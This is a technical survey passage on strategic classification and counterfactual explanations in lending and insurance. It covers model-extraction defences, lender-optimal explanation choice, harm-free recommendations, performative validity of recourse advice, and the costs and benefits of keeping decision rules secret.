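To prevent extraction, organisations often limit the number of queries or look for suspicious patterns in them. PRADA, for example, raises an alarm when a user's queries have an unusual distribution. Such defences made sense when copying a model took many thousands of predictions. They are much less useful against attacks that can copy a linear rule with 1 query, some random forests with about 100, or a neural network with 250 (at 92% fidelity). A limit that stopped the one-query attack would also stop honest applicants from receiving any advice.

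Aïvodji and colleagues give two further reasons for doubt. Their attacker does not use earlier answers to choose later queries, so the queries show no sign of a search and could all be sent in one batch. The attacker can also split the queries among several accounts. With 50 accounts, 250 queries come to five each, no more than a careful applicant might send while comparing plans.

Some attacks might be detectable because their queries look much stranger than others. An attacker who knows nothing about the training data has to invent people at random, and many of them will have impossible combinations of age, job and income. Someone using AUTOLYCUS sends long series of inputs that differ in one feature, and someone using the Tree Reconstruction Attack keeps asking about the exact centres of boxes. A monitor could look for any of these patterns, but it would miss an attacker with realistic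 records, who also gets the most faithful copy. A monitor that watches only requests for explanations would miss CUTPURSE completely.

In the signalling game of Kumari and colleagues, the system waits for a malicious user to deviate from ordinary behaviour. An attacker who copies a model with realistic queries can behave like an honest user throughout, then search the copy in private. A watermark, a hidden pattern that the copy inherits and that lets the owner prove the theft, does not help either. Aïvodji and colleagues note that it works only if the attacker puts the copy where the owner can query it.

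A lender can make it harder to open extra accounts by checking the identity of everyone who asks, but applicants may still share their letters. Otto and colleagues work out what shared letters reveal when nobody chose the queries in order to copy the model. If a lender with a linear model rejected someone at (4, 5) and approved someone at (6, 5), it must also reject anyone at (2, 5), who is on the same line but further from the approved applicant. Decisions alone determine only some other cases, but one letter containing an exact nearest counterfactual under straight-line distance is enough to determine them all.

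## A lender that chooses explanations knowing applicants will act on them

Applicants who only want a loan may change their records in response to the lender's rule or explanations, even though they have no use for a copy of its model. A lender that expects this can account for it when choosing its rule and explanations.

### Committing to a rule

Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters set out the standard model of such reactions in *Strategic Classification*. Their opening example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Once parents know the rule, they can buy books that nobody reads.

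In the game, Jury publishes a rule f that labels every record +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant, whose true record is x, can change it to y at a cost c(x, y) and then receives f(y) − c(x, y). Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so Contestant changes a rejected record only if some accepted record costs less than 2 to reach. If Δ(x) is the record that Contestant ends up with and h is the correct classification, Jury's payoff is

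Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

Jury tries to classify the original record x correctly, so every change counts as gaming in this model, even one that makes the applicant a better borrower.

The best rule is easy to find when costs are *separable*, which means that

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Books are an example, since going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Contestant always moves to the accepted record with the lowest c₂. If Jury accepts one record, it can therefore accept every record with an equal or higher c₂ without changing who gets in. The best rule is then a single threshold on c₂, which Jury can choose by testing candidate thresholds on past data, even if h is too complicated to learn efficiently.

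For general costs, finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, cannot be found in polynomial time unless P equals another complexity class, PLS.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They guessed how hard or damaging each change would be for a spammer. For example, removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message, while adding words is easy. Their rule beat a standard linear classifier even when there was little gaming and their guesses were somewhat wrong. But they calculated the spammers' responses from a formula rather than observing real ones.

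The model also assumes that Contestant sees the whole rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) examines whether a lender gains by hiding the rule.

### Choosing which counterfactuals to give

*Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) studies applicants who know much less. The lender has a rule π and a set A of at most k approved records, which it uses as counterfactual explanations. Each rejected applicant sees one record from A, and knows neither the rule nor what other applicants were told. The loan is worth 1 to the applicant, who makes the recommended change if its cost is at most 1. An applicant's *region of adaptation* is the set of records they would be willing to move to.

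The lender maximises

u(π, A) = Σ P(x | π, A) · π(x) · (P(y = 1 | x) − γ)

The sum runs over all possible records x. P(x | π, A) is the share of applicants who have record x after everyone has reacted, π(x) is the probability of approval, and P(y = 1 | x) is the probability of repayment. The constant γ is the cost of making a loan, as a fraction of what a repaid loan brings in. If γ is 0.8, the lender gains 0.2 on a repaid loan and loses 0.8 on a default. When an applicant would act on several explanations in A, the lender gives the one with the highest probability of repayment.

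The cap k is meant to protect the policy. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez write that without it, an adversary could pose as many different people and reconstruct the entire policy from the explanations.

Finding the best set A of explanations is NP-hard. The proof uses Set Cover, the problem of deciding whether k sets from a given collection together contain every element. Each element represents a group of rejected applicants, and each set represents an explanation that only the groups in it can follow. The lender then earns the maximum profit with k explanations exactly when k sets cover all the elements, so an efficient method for choosing explanations would also solve Set Cover efficiently.

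An approximate solution is much easier, because the profit is *submodular*. If A is contained in a larger set B, then for any further explanation x,

u(A ∪ {x}) − u(A) ≥ u(B ∪ {x}) − u(B)

An explanation adds less profit when the set already contains more explanations, because some of the applicants who would follow it already have advice that is as good for the lender. Adding an explanation never reduces the profit as long as the lender's decision rule stays fixed.

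A *greedy* algorithm starts with no explanations and repeatedly adds the one that raises profit most. At every step, adding all k explanations from the best possible set would close the gap between the current profit and the maximum. By submodularity, at least one of them must close at least 1/k of that gap, and the greedy choice closes no less. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is never more than 1/e. The algorithm therefore guarantees the lender at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum profit.

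### Three groups and one explanation

Suppose a lender with γ = 0.8 has rejected three groups of 100 applicants each. It can recommend three approved records, X, Y and Z, and no applicant will put in more than 1 unit of effort to reach any of them.

| Explanation | Repayment rate | Cost to group 1 | Cost to group 2 | Cost to group 3 | Profit if it is the only explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
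| X | 89% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 300 × 0.09 = 27 |
| Y | 92% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 200 × 0.12 = 24 |
| Z | 95% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 100 × 0.15 = 15 |

If the lender can give only one explanation, it chooses X. X has the lowest repayment rate of the three, but every applicant can follow it.

If the lender may use two explanations, the greedy algorithm keeps X and adds either Y or Z, for a profit of 33. Y earns 24 alone but adds only 6 here, because groups 1 and 2 would have followed X anyway. The best pair, Y and Z, earns 39. The greedy choice earns 85% of that, which is above the guarantee.

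The lender can earn even more by changing its approval rule at the same time. Suppose another 100 applicants already have record X, and the lender has been approving them at a profit of 0.09 each. If they could reach Y with effort equivalent to 0.4, the lender would earn 0.12 each by rejecting them and recommending Y. These applicants, who used to get a loan worth 1 with no effort, would then gain only 0.6. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that, for a given set of explanations, the most profitable rule rejects creditworthy applicants whenever the loan is worth the effort of moving to a recommended record with a higher repayment rate. The only exception is for applicants whose record is itself one of the explanations.

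When the lender can also change its decision rule, an extra explanation may reduce its profit. In an example from the paper, if the lender recommends only the best record, all applicants move to it and the profit is 0.9. Recommending a mediocre record as well lowers the profit to 0.5, because the lender must then approve the 80% of applicants who already have that record, and they no longer have a reason to improve. A randomised version of the greedy algorithm still guarantees 1/e, or about 37%, of the maximum profit.

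### Results on credit data

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested both algorithms on about 1.27 million loans made through LendingClub between 2007 and 2018, and on the records of 30,000 credit card holders. They sorted the loans into 400 types and the card holders into 3,200. In the main comparison, k was 5% of the number of types, which allowed 20 explanations for the loans and 160 for the cards. They measured how hard a change was by how many percentiles a person had to move on the feature that changed most.

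The lender earned more with either algorithm than by giving no explanations, giving the ones that took the least effort to follow, or giving a varied set that as many people as possible could follow. Choosing the rule and the explanations together helped most when changes took little effort. On the card data, choosing only the explanations led to little improvement for most people. Those records include overdue payments, which nobody can erase, so people often couldn't change their records to match the approved ones. Many more people improved when the lender chose its rule and explanations together.

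The greedy algorithm also concentrated on the age groups with the most people and gave no explanations suited to anyone over 60. A quota of explanations for each age group spread the improvement more evenly, and the greedy method still guarantees half of the maximum under such quotas.

These gains are simulated, since no customer in either dataset received an explanation. By contrast, a field experiment in Kenya has measured how real people respond to a published rule. The improvement in repayment is also assumed. Like Shrivastava and colleagues, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez assume that people who move to a new record repay like those who already had it, and they acknowledge that this is likely to be wrong in practice. They also chose γ so that the ordinary rule would reject half of the people. For the LendingClub data, this produces terms that few real lenders would use. γ is 0.97, so the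 lender rejects anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is below 97%, and it earns only 0.03 even when repayment is certain.

### Explanations that leave nobody worse off

An applicant who acts on an explanation can lose by it if the explanation misrepresents the model. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, ask which explanations rule this out. Their main example is a car insurer that predicts a customer's accident costs, g(x), and sets the premium accordingly. A customer who changes their record from x₀ to x has utility

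u(g, x) = −g(x) − c(x₀, x)

The change is *non-harmful* if u(g, x) ≥ u(g, x₀), that is, if the premium falls by at least as much as the change costs.

Suppose the insurer explains its model with a simpler formula f, and the customer picks the change that looks best under f. Vo and colleagues prove that the explanation is safe for customers with every possible cost function only if

f(x₀) − f(x) ≤ g(x₀) − g(x)

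for every x that really would lower the prediction. The formula must never overstate the saving. This is a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. A formula could satisfy it and still promise a saving from some change that actually raises the premium.

A local approximation can easily break the condition. In a worked example, the prediction is g(x) = x² and the customer starts at x = 5, where the prediction is 25. The insurer provides the tangent line there, f(x) = 10x − 25. Lowering x costs the customer 9 per point for the first three points, and the cost rises steeply after that.

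| Change | Saving according to the line | Actual saving | Cost | Actual net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 4.5 | 5 | 4.75 | 4.5 | +0.25 |
| From 5 to 4 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| From 5 to 2 | 30 | 21 | 27 | −6 |

The line makes the move to 2 look best, with an expected net gain of 3. The customer follows it and loses 6, when a change of half a point would have been worthwhile. The line has exactly the right slope at 5, and the harm comes from using it far from that point.

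Attributions can also mislead customers about which way to change a feature. Vo and colleagues give the example of a model g(x) = x₁ − x₂² and a customer at (16, 4). Raising x₂ lowers the prediction. But the SHAP value of x₂ is −3 if the feature ranges evenly from 2 to 5 among customers, and +12 if it ranges evenly from 2 to 8. The model and the customer are the same in both cases, so the customer cannot use the sign of the value to decide whether to raise or lower x₂.

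Their solution is for the insurer to recommend an action. The insurer describes one alternative record and the exact prediction the customer would receive with it. The customer can then compare the known results of changing and not changing, and changes only if that leaves them better off. Counterfactual explanations have this form if they include the new prediction.

Vo and colleagues also prove that the insurer loses nothing by using only recommendations, because it can directly recommend any non-harmful changes that another explanation would lead customers to make. It can choose these recommendations from customers' records only if people with the same record respond to the same explanation in the same way. Three customers with identical records might make three different changes in response to a formula if they differ in how hard they find each change. A single recommendation can produce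 at most two responses, since each customer either follows it or changes nothing. Vo and colleagues suggest that the insurer could first ask customers which kinds of change they prefer.

In a simulation with 100 customers and a more complicated curve, acting on a local approximation of the model left 49% of them worse off, and acting on LIME left 95% worse off. Recommendations harmed nobody, even though the researchers generated them at random. This shows that the guarantee is weak, since customers ignore useless recommendations and so are not harmed by them.

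### Whose interest the advice serves

A lender can meet the no-harm condition and still choose advice for its own benefit. In the three-group example, the lender's best pair of explanations is Y and Z, so it recommends Y to groups 1 and 2 and Z to group 3, even though X would have required less effort from all three groups.

| | Net gain with the lender's choice | Net gain with X |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
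| Group 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Group 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Every number is positive, so both policies pass the test. But under the policy the lender chooses, applicants gain less than half of what they could have.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez defend such choices by arguing that larger improvements are likely to benefit people in the long run. They describe a student with a 16% risk of default. To follow the easiest explanation, the student would cut their monthly card bill by about $150, which would lower the risk to 13%. To follow the one the lender prefers, they would cut it by about $400, which would lower the risk to 11%. The student may well be better off with less debt, but the model measures only the lender's profit and uses how hard the change is for the student only to predict whether they will make it.

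Vo and colleagues also let the decision maker pursue its own goals as long as nobody is harmed. They trained the model and the recommendations together on German credit records. The lender's predictions were more accurate than with standard counterfactuals. Their F1 score, which balances wrong approvals against missed good borrowers, was 0.90, compared with 0.84 to 0.86. However, only 84% of the simulated applicants found the recommendations worth following, while all of them followed the standard counterfactuals.

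The lender can also learn about applicants from which recommendations they choose. In *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a lender offers each rejected applicant several records they could move to, with the chance of approval at each. Applicants weigh each offer by subtracting αd from the chance of approval, where d is the distance they would have to move and α measures how hard change is for them. Suppose one offer is at distance 1 with a 60% chance of approval, and another is at distance 3 with a 90% chance. An applicant who picks the second must have 0.9 − 3α > 0.6 − α, so their α is below 0.15. From many such choices, the lender can estimate how people would react to a new rule before introducing it. Publishing the rule would destroy this information, because applicants would adapt before applying and the lender would never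 see their original records.

To help applicants contest decisions that have already been made, Huang and Grote (2026) propose in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that applicants be allowed to test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own choosing. A member of group 2 who was told to aim for Y could then ask about X and discover the easier option.

### When many people follow the advice

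All of these designs give advice about a fixed model. Advice can stop working once many people have followed it and the lender has retrained its model, as with the dummy credit card accounts that Avasarala and colleagues describe. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 80%. Of its past applicants, 1,000 had a second credit account, and 90% of them repaid. Another 1,000 had only one account, and 60% of them repaid. Other lenders had offered second accounts to reliable people, and having one does not make anyone more likely to repay.

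The lender rejects applicants who have one account and advises them, through a counterfactual explanation, to open another. Some open one and don't use it, which costs almost nothing and doesn't change their 60% repayment rate. The lender then retrains its model on the old and new data together.

| Rejected applicants who open an account | Repayment rate of everyone with two accounts | Retrained model's decision for them |
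|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | Approve |
| 250 | 84% | Approve |
| 500 | 80% | Approve |
| 600 | 78.8% | Reject |
| 1,000 | 75% | Reject |

Once 600 people have followed the advice, it stops working. The retrained model also rejects the original 1,000 account holders, who did nothing and still repay at 90%. The lender loses good customers, and it has lost money on the followers it approved before retraining. With γ = 0.8, the formula of Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez would have predicted a profit of 0.1 on each follower instead of the actual loss of 0.2, because it assumes that followers repay at the same rate as earlier account holders.

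König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, analyse when advice survives its own success. They assume that the lender retrains on a mixture

α · P(before) + (1 − α) · P(after)

where P(before) describes the original applicants and P(after) describes the rejected ones once they have acted. Advice is *performatively valid* if, for every α between 0 and 1, the best retrained model still approves the records that the original model approved. Telling people to open an account fails this test, because it works with 250 followers but not with 600.

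They prove that advice is valid if

A ⊥ L′ | X′

Here A is the action an applicant took on the system's advice, X′ is their new record and L′ is their true outcome afterwards. The formula means that once the applicant's new record is known, learning which advice they followed adds no information about the outcome. The account example violates this condition because, among people with two accounts, those who opened the second on advice repay at 60% and the others at 90%.

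When all the relevant common causes are in the data, the condition can fail in only two ways, and both involve features that are effects of the outcome rather than causes of it. The account is an effect, because other lenders offered it to applicants for being reliable. König and colleagues give an example much like one from Miller and colleagues, in which a company screens software engineers. A master's degree is a cause of being qualified, while activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, is an effect. Advice to increase GitHub activity fails in the same way as advice to open an account, because applicants can use tools that post changes every day without becoming more qualified.

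Advice to change a cause can also fail if an effect helped determine who received the advice. In an example from the paper, half of the applicants have a degree. Each applicant also has a hidden level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are active.

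The company accepts a type of applicant if at least half of that type are qualified. It accepts people with a degree, of whom 55% are qualified, and rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have autonomy of 0.55 or less. It advises the people it rejects to get a degree. Getting one really helps those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55, but they are only 18% of the people who receive the advice. Afterwards, everyone who followed the advice looks like any other applicant with a degree. If these people make up a fifth of the new training data, the share of degree holders who are qualified falls to 43%, and the retrained model rejects all degree holders.

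The company would have to ignore GitHub activity in its decisions as well as its advice to rule this out completely, and its predictions might become much less accurate. König and colleagues identify two situations in which advising only about causes is enough. In one, the hidden influences change before the person reapplies, as someone's mood might. In the other, the new record reveals as much about the hidden influences as the old one did, which is true of many models in which effects add up.

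They compared three kinds of advice in simulations: ordinary counterfactuals, causal recourse, and the improvement-focused recourse that König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup had proposed earlier. Causal recourse accounts for an action's knock-on effects but aims only at approval. Improvement-focused recourse aims to improve the true outcome, so it recommends changes only to the causes of that outcome. In a test based on college admissions data, acceptance rates for the first two fell by nearly 80% after retraining, while the rate for improvement-focused recourse stayed the same, as it did in all five tests on artificial data.

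The size of the drop is weak evidence of how often ordinary counterfactuals fail in practice. Each test had one cause and one effect, and König and colleagues deliberately made the effect easier to change, so the first two methods always recommended changing it. The college data came with an assumed causal graph and a linear model fitted to it. The tests do show that the failure can be severe when faking is easier than improving, which is also when applicants have the strongest reason to fake.

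### Applicants who keep asking with invented records

The models make different assumptions about what applicants and lenders know, and about who is telling the truth.

| Model | Costs | What the applicant knows | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Classification* | Both sides know them | The whole rule | Nothing about the reported record |
| Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez | The lender knows them | One explanation | The first record, and the repayment rate at the new one |
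| Vo and colleagues on harm | The applicant knows their own | One recommendation and its prediction | The prediction |
| Vo, Reddy and colleagues on new rules | The lender knows the distances but not each person's α | Several recommendations and their chances of approval | The first record |
| König and colleagues | The method that chooses the advice needs them | One piece of advice | The action, which the applicant must really carry out |

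An applicant who can submit invented records for free can learn more than one explanation reveals. If the lender recommends only Y and Z, a member of group 2 can submit X as their own record, see that the lender approves it, and save 0.2 by aiming for X instead. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested the effect of leaks by giving some people a second explanation, picked at random from the lender's set, and the lender kept a clear advantage. But a leaked explanation can reveal only records that the lender chose to recommend, while a search can find any approved record. The version that also changes the rule would reject X, and so block this shortcut, if moving to Y were worthwhile for people at X.

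The cap k doesn't protect the rule from such an applicant either. It limits how many different explanations the lender uses, but every answer also includes a decision. With the LendingClub data sorted into 400 types of record, the applicant could learn the whole rule from 400 queries, one for each type, however few explanations the lender gave. The applicant would then know the rule, as Contestant does in *Strategic Classification*, and the lender would need a rule that works when everybody knows it.

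Repeated queries can also protect honest people. The insurance customer who planned to move from 5 to 2 could first have asked for a quote at 2, learned that the saving was 21 rather than 30, and stayed at 5. Vo and colleagues assume that customers do not explore like this. They point out that loan applications may involve fees and credit checks, and that insurers may limit repeated requests to protect their models. Their assumption is reasonable where those obstacles exist, but much less so for a free online simulator.

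A false first record would undermine the method for predicting how applicants will react to a new rule. Suppose an applicant whose true ratings are (5, 5) first reports (4, 5) to see what advice the lender gives, then applies again with the true ratings. The applicant hasn't changed, but the lender records a one-point improvement and concludes that improving takes this person little effort.

Applicants can also game advice about causes. König and colleagues model an action as a real change to a feature, such as paying off a debt. If enough applicants move their debts into a relative's name instead, a low reported debt will stop predicting repayment, just as the second account did. The lender can rely on the guarantee for causal features only if it checks that applicants have made the changes they report.

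## Whether revealing less prevents gaming

A lender could try to avoid these problems by telling applicants nothing about its rule, so that they don't know what to change. For example, the rejected applicant at (4, 5) can get the loan by adding one point to the debt rating, but not by adding one point to the income rating. An applicant who knows the weights will choose debt, but one who has to guess may waste the effort on income or decide not to try.

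Secrecy can also help honest applicants. If nobody can game the rule, the lender can keep its threshold at 5 instead of raising it to 6.2 as a defence, and good applicants between those thresholds still get the loan without spending anything. *Strategic Classification* notes that such secrecy is a major concern in credit scoring.

All of this assumes that the rule stays secret. Hardt and his co-authors doubted that it would, because classifiers leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. Sixteen approvals and rejections were enough to locate the lender's line. People can also pool what they know, as volunteers in Germany did when they collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the SCHUFA credit score. Applicants therefore often have a rough idea of a secret rule, and the lender needs to know whether a rough idea does less damage than exact knowledge.

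### Good applicants who guess wrong

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measure the damage with the *price of opacity*:

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

f is the lender's rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess at it. The first term is the share of applicants the lender misclassifies when they respond to their guess, and the second is the share it misclassifies when they respond to the real rule. If the difference is positive, secrecy makes the lender less accurate. In this comparison, the lender first chooses a rule that accounts for gaming, such as the threshold of 6.2, and then keeps it secret.

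Suppose that everyone with an original score of 5 or more would repay and nobody else would, and that changing one's record doesn't affect repayment. As before, an applicant will spend no more than it takes to gain 1.2 points.

| Applicants think the threshold is | Good applicants the lender rejects, by original score |
|---|---|
| 6.2 (correct) | None |
| 6.1 | 5 to 6.2 |
| 6.3 | 5 to 5.1 |
| 5 | 5 to 6.2 |

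A guess of 6.1 is wrong only about people who score between 6.1 and the real threshold of 6.2. But everyone who starts between 5 and 6.1 moves to exactly 6.1, so the lender rejects them all. A guess that is too high, such as 6.3, does less harm because it discourages only the few applicants who can't reach it.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy makes a lender's decisions less accurate if the share of applicants whose decision it changes is more than twice the lender's error rate under an open rule. Suppose the error rate is 5% and secrecy changes the decision for 15% of applicants. Secrecy can correct old mistakes for at most 5% of applicants, so it must introduce new ones for at least 10%. They also show that every applicant whose decision changes would have got the loan under the open rule but doesn't get it under the secret one.

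One study tested secrecy on 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, an American lending platform, with simulated applicants who learned the lender's rule from examples of other people's decisions. When applicants had few examples, keeping the rule secret lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the creditworthy applicants were denied a loan they would have received under a public rule. With 4,096 examples, secrecy still lowered accuracy by about 4 points, because many applicants changed their applications in the right direction but not by enough.

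Prosper also recorded social connections between its users, so the researchers could simulate what each person would learn from their network. In the simulation, one woman would have got the loan with her true record. Almost everyone she could learn from had been refused, so she changed her record to look less like theirs, and the lender rejected her because of the change. People with few connections did worst.

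Even perfect secrecy would have gained this lender little. With fully informed applicants, the rule designed to account for gaming was about as accurate as an ordinary linear classifier was on applicants who changed nothing (84%). Secrecy would still have spared applicants from having to adapt. The results are limited because the "true" labels were Prosper's own risk scores rather than repayments, and a formula generated the applicants' responses. Hiding the rule can also make the lender's decisions more accurate than publishing it would, if applicants' wrong guesses happen to cancel the lender's errors. A lender that could predict those guesses could design its rule around them.

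### Applicants who know the old rules

Universities often publish past cutoff scores, and new applicants aim for them. Shao and colleagues ask whether a decision-maker gains by hiding its current rule from people who know the earlier ones. In their model, applicants arrive one at a time, and each may present a record that differs from their true one. The decision-maker decides, then learns whether the applicant was qualified, and may change its rule before the next applicant arrives.

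In a *manipulation graph*, each node is a possible record, and an arrow from x to x′ means that an applicant whose true record is x can present x′. Every record also has an arrow to itself, since anyone can present their true record. Four quantities determine how many mistakes the lender makes.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k_out | The largest number of records that any one applicant can present |
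| k_in | The largest number of true records that could lie behind the same presented record |
| d, the *Littlestone dimension* | The number of mistakes that even the best deterministic learner may have to make to find the right rule when nobody manipulates |
| γ, between 0 and 1 | How long applicants remember old rules |

With 1,024 candidate rules, for example, d is at most 10, because a learner that predicts whatever most of the remaining candidates predict eliminates at least half of them with every mistake.

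Applicants who can't see the current rule respond to a weighted average of the old ones. The weights are proportional to 1 for the most recent old rule, γ for the one before it, γ² for the one before that, and so on. If γ is close to 0, applicants respond almost entirely to the latest rule they know. If γ is 0.9 and the history is long, the last ten rules they know make up 65% of the average.

Old rules can mislead good applicants for some time after a change. Suppose a lender has long approved people who bring a guarantor, then learns that for one group it should instead approve those who show savings. Good applicants from this group can do either. If the lender doesn't announce the change and γ is 0.9, the next seven of them still bring a guarantor, because the old rule still has more than half the weight, and the lender wrongly rejects them all. If γ is 0.99, it wrongly rejects 69. In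 both cases, it would have approved these applicants if it had announced the change.

Wrong guesses also make it harder for the lender to learn. Suppose 20 kinds of applicant can all present the same standard record, but only one kind repays, and the lender starts by rejecting everybody. If the rule is open, an applicant who would repay sees that no change would help and presents their true record. The lender rejects them, finds out that they would have repaid, and now knows which kind to approve. If the rule is hidden and the applicant guesses that the standard record has a better chance, the lender finds out only that someone with that record would have repaid. It can't tell which of the 20 kinds that person was, and if it approves the standard record, the other 19 kinds will present it too.

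### What the mistake bounds mean

The next table gives the number of mistakes in the worst case, leaving out constant factors. Some algorithm never makes more mistakes than the *upper bound*, and every deterministic algorithm makes at least as many as the *lower bound* in certain cases.

| Applicants respond to | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| The current rule, and stay put if no change would help | k_out · d | k_out · d |
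| The current rule, but may move even if no change would help | k_in · k_out · d, times a logarithm | k_in · k_out · d |
| A weighted average of past rules | k_in · k_out · d / (1 − γ), times a logarithm | d / (1 − γ) in some cases; k_in · k_out · d in others, with γ close to 0 |

When applicants know only past rules, the number of candidate rules also limits the lender's mistakes. If the lender approves anyone whom at least one remaining candidate rule would approve, it makes at most two mistakes per candidate rule.

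If γ = 0.9 and k_in = 20, then 1/(1 − γ) is 10, and the upper bound is larger by a factor of about 10 × 20 = 200, times the logarithm, than with an open rule and applicants who stay put when no change would help. Shao and colleagues prove that some cases require a factor on the order of 10, and that others require one on the order of 20 if applicants remember only the latest rule. Whether any case requires both factors at once, for a combined factor of about 200, is an open problem.

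The upper bound has a factor of 10 because the algorithm waits for several mistakes before each change of rule, 12 at γ = 0.9. By then the current rule makes up at least two thirds of the average, so applicants who can get approved under it will do so. If the lender changed its rule after every mistake, applicants would not have time to learn the current one.

These factors describe how mistakes grow, not how many a real lender would make. In the case behind the factor of 10, a lender with an open rule needs to make only one mistake. If there are enough candidate rules, the proof shows that a lender with a hidden rule can be forced to make at least 2 mistakes when γ is 0.9, 15 when it is 0.99 and 144 when it is 0.999. When k_out is also 20 and d = 1, the printed formulas give an upper bound of about 144,000 mistakes.

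The model assumes a powerful adversary who chooses who applies, in what order, and what applicants do when two options look equally good to them. Because the learner is deterministic, the adversary can also predict what it will do. A lender that chose its rule partly at random would be harder to exploit, but Shao and colleagues leave that case open. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2023), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, find that a learner needs randomness against an adversary who selects the applicants, but does better when it is open with the applicants.

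Two other assumptions make the model a poor fit for lending. In the model, the lender always learns whether an applicant was qualified, but a real lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. The model also requires that some rule classifies everyone correctly after they have responded to it. The result is most relevant to organisations that keep changing their rules. If a rule has never changed, applicants who know the past rules also know the current one, so hiding it achieves nothing.

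Applicants who experiment can cause a lender to make more mistakes than applicants who rely only on past results. Shao and colleagues consider people who usually choose the record that has done best in the past but occasionally try another. With common settings for how often they experiment, the lender's mistakes grow without limit as more people apply, even if the lender is choosing between only two rules.

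### Telling applicants part of the rule

A lender can also reveal partial information about its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) let the lender announce a set of possible rules, which must include the real one. For example, saying "We do not consider collateral" rules out every rule that uses collateral.

In one of the paper's examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and applicants are qualified at 1.9 or above. Approval is worth 1, and raising a score costs 1 per point. If the lender reveals its threshold, the best it can choose is 2, the highest possible score. Everyone above 1 then raises their score to 2, so the lender wrongly approves everyone who started between 1 and 1.9, and its accuracy is 55%.

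Now suppose applicants think there is a 90% chance that the threshold is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, and the lender confirms only that it is one of the two. Someone at 1.5 can move up 0.3 for a 90% chance of approval or 0.5 for certainty. They choose the smaller move, and the lender rejects them because the threshold is actually 2. Someone at 1.95 already expects a 90% chance and can gain the other 10% by moving only 0.05, so they move to 2 and get approved. The dividing line is at 1.9, where the 0.1 move to 2 offsets the extra 10% chance, and the lender classifies everyone correctly.

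This lender told applicants only what they already believed, so the example shows that saying nothing works better than full disclosure. If applicants start with other beliefs, a partial announcement can work better than either. Suppose they think the threshold has a 90% chance of being 1, a 9% chance of being 1.8 and a 1% chance of being 2.

| The lender says | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "The threshold is 2" | 55% |
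| Nothing | 95.5% |
| "The threshold is not 1" | 100% |

If the lender says nothing, the applicant at 1.95 won't give up 0.05 for an extra 1% chance, so they lose a loan they deserve. Once the lender rules out 1, the remaining beliefs are 90% and 10% again.

To use this method, the lender must know what applicants believe, and Cohen and colleagues assume that they all believe the same thing. Even then, finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs. The method also depends on applicants staying wrong. In the example, they are 90% sure of a threshold that the lender does not use, and an applicant could discover the mistake by submitting an invented record with a score of 1.8.

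### Catching people who fake

In most models of secrecy, the lender has to accept every record an applicant presents. A lender that can check records has another defence. *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification* (Barsotti, Koçer and Santos, 2022) simulates a bank that varies how precise its explanations are and how well it detects faking.

The simulation has 100 people. Each has a real feature x₁, such as true income, and an observable feature x₂, such as declared income, both between 0 and 1. Whether they repay depends only on x₁, and the bank's decision depends only on x₂. The bank gives the people it rejects an estimate of its threshold, with random error of standard deviation σ. They can then improve, which raises both features, or fake, which raises only x₂. If f is the gap between declared and real income, the bank detects the fake with probability

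f^(1/φ)

where a higher φ means better detection. Approval is worth 1. In the main setting, improving costs 3 per unit and faking 1.5 per unit, and anyone the bank catches loses 4.5 as well as the loan.

Take someone with an income of 0.4 who correctly believes that the threshold is 0.5.

| | Improve by 0.1 | Fake 0.1, weak detection (φ = 1/3) | Fake 0.1, better detection (φ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
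| Chance of detection | None | 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected value of approval | 1 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Cost of the change | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Expected penalty | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.45 |
| Net gain | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

With weak detection, this person fakes. With better detection, they earn more money instead.

When detection was weak, precise explanations led the bank to approve more people who could not repay (false positives), because applicants just below the threshold faked exactly as much as they needed to. Vaguer explanations reduced the problem at all five levels of faking cost that Barsotti and colleagues tried, because some people overestimated the threshold and gave up, while others underestimated it and fell short. When detection was good, precise explanations did not increase false positives, so the bank had no need to be vague.

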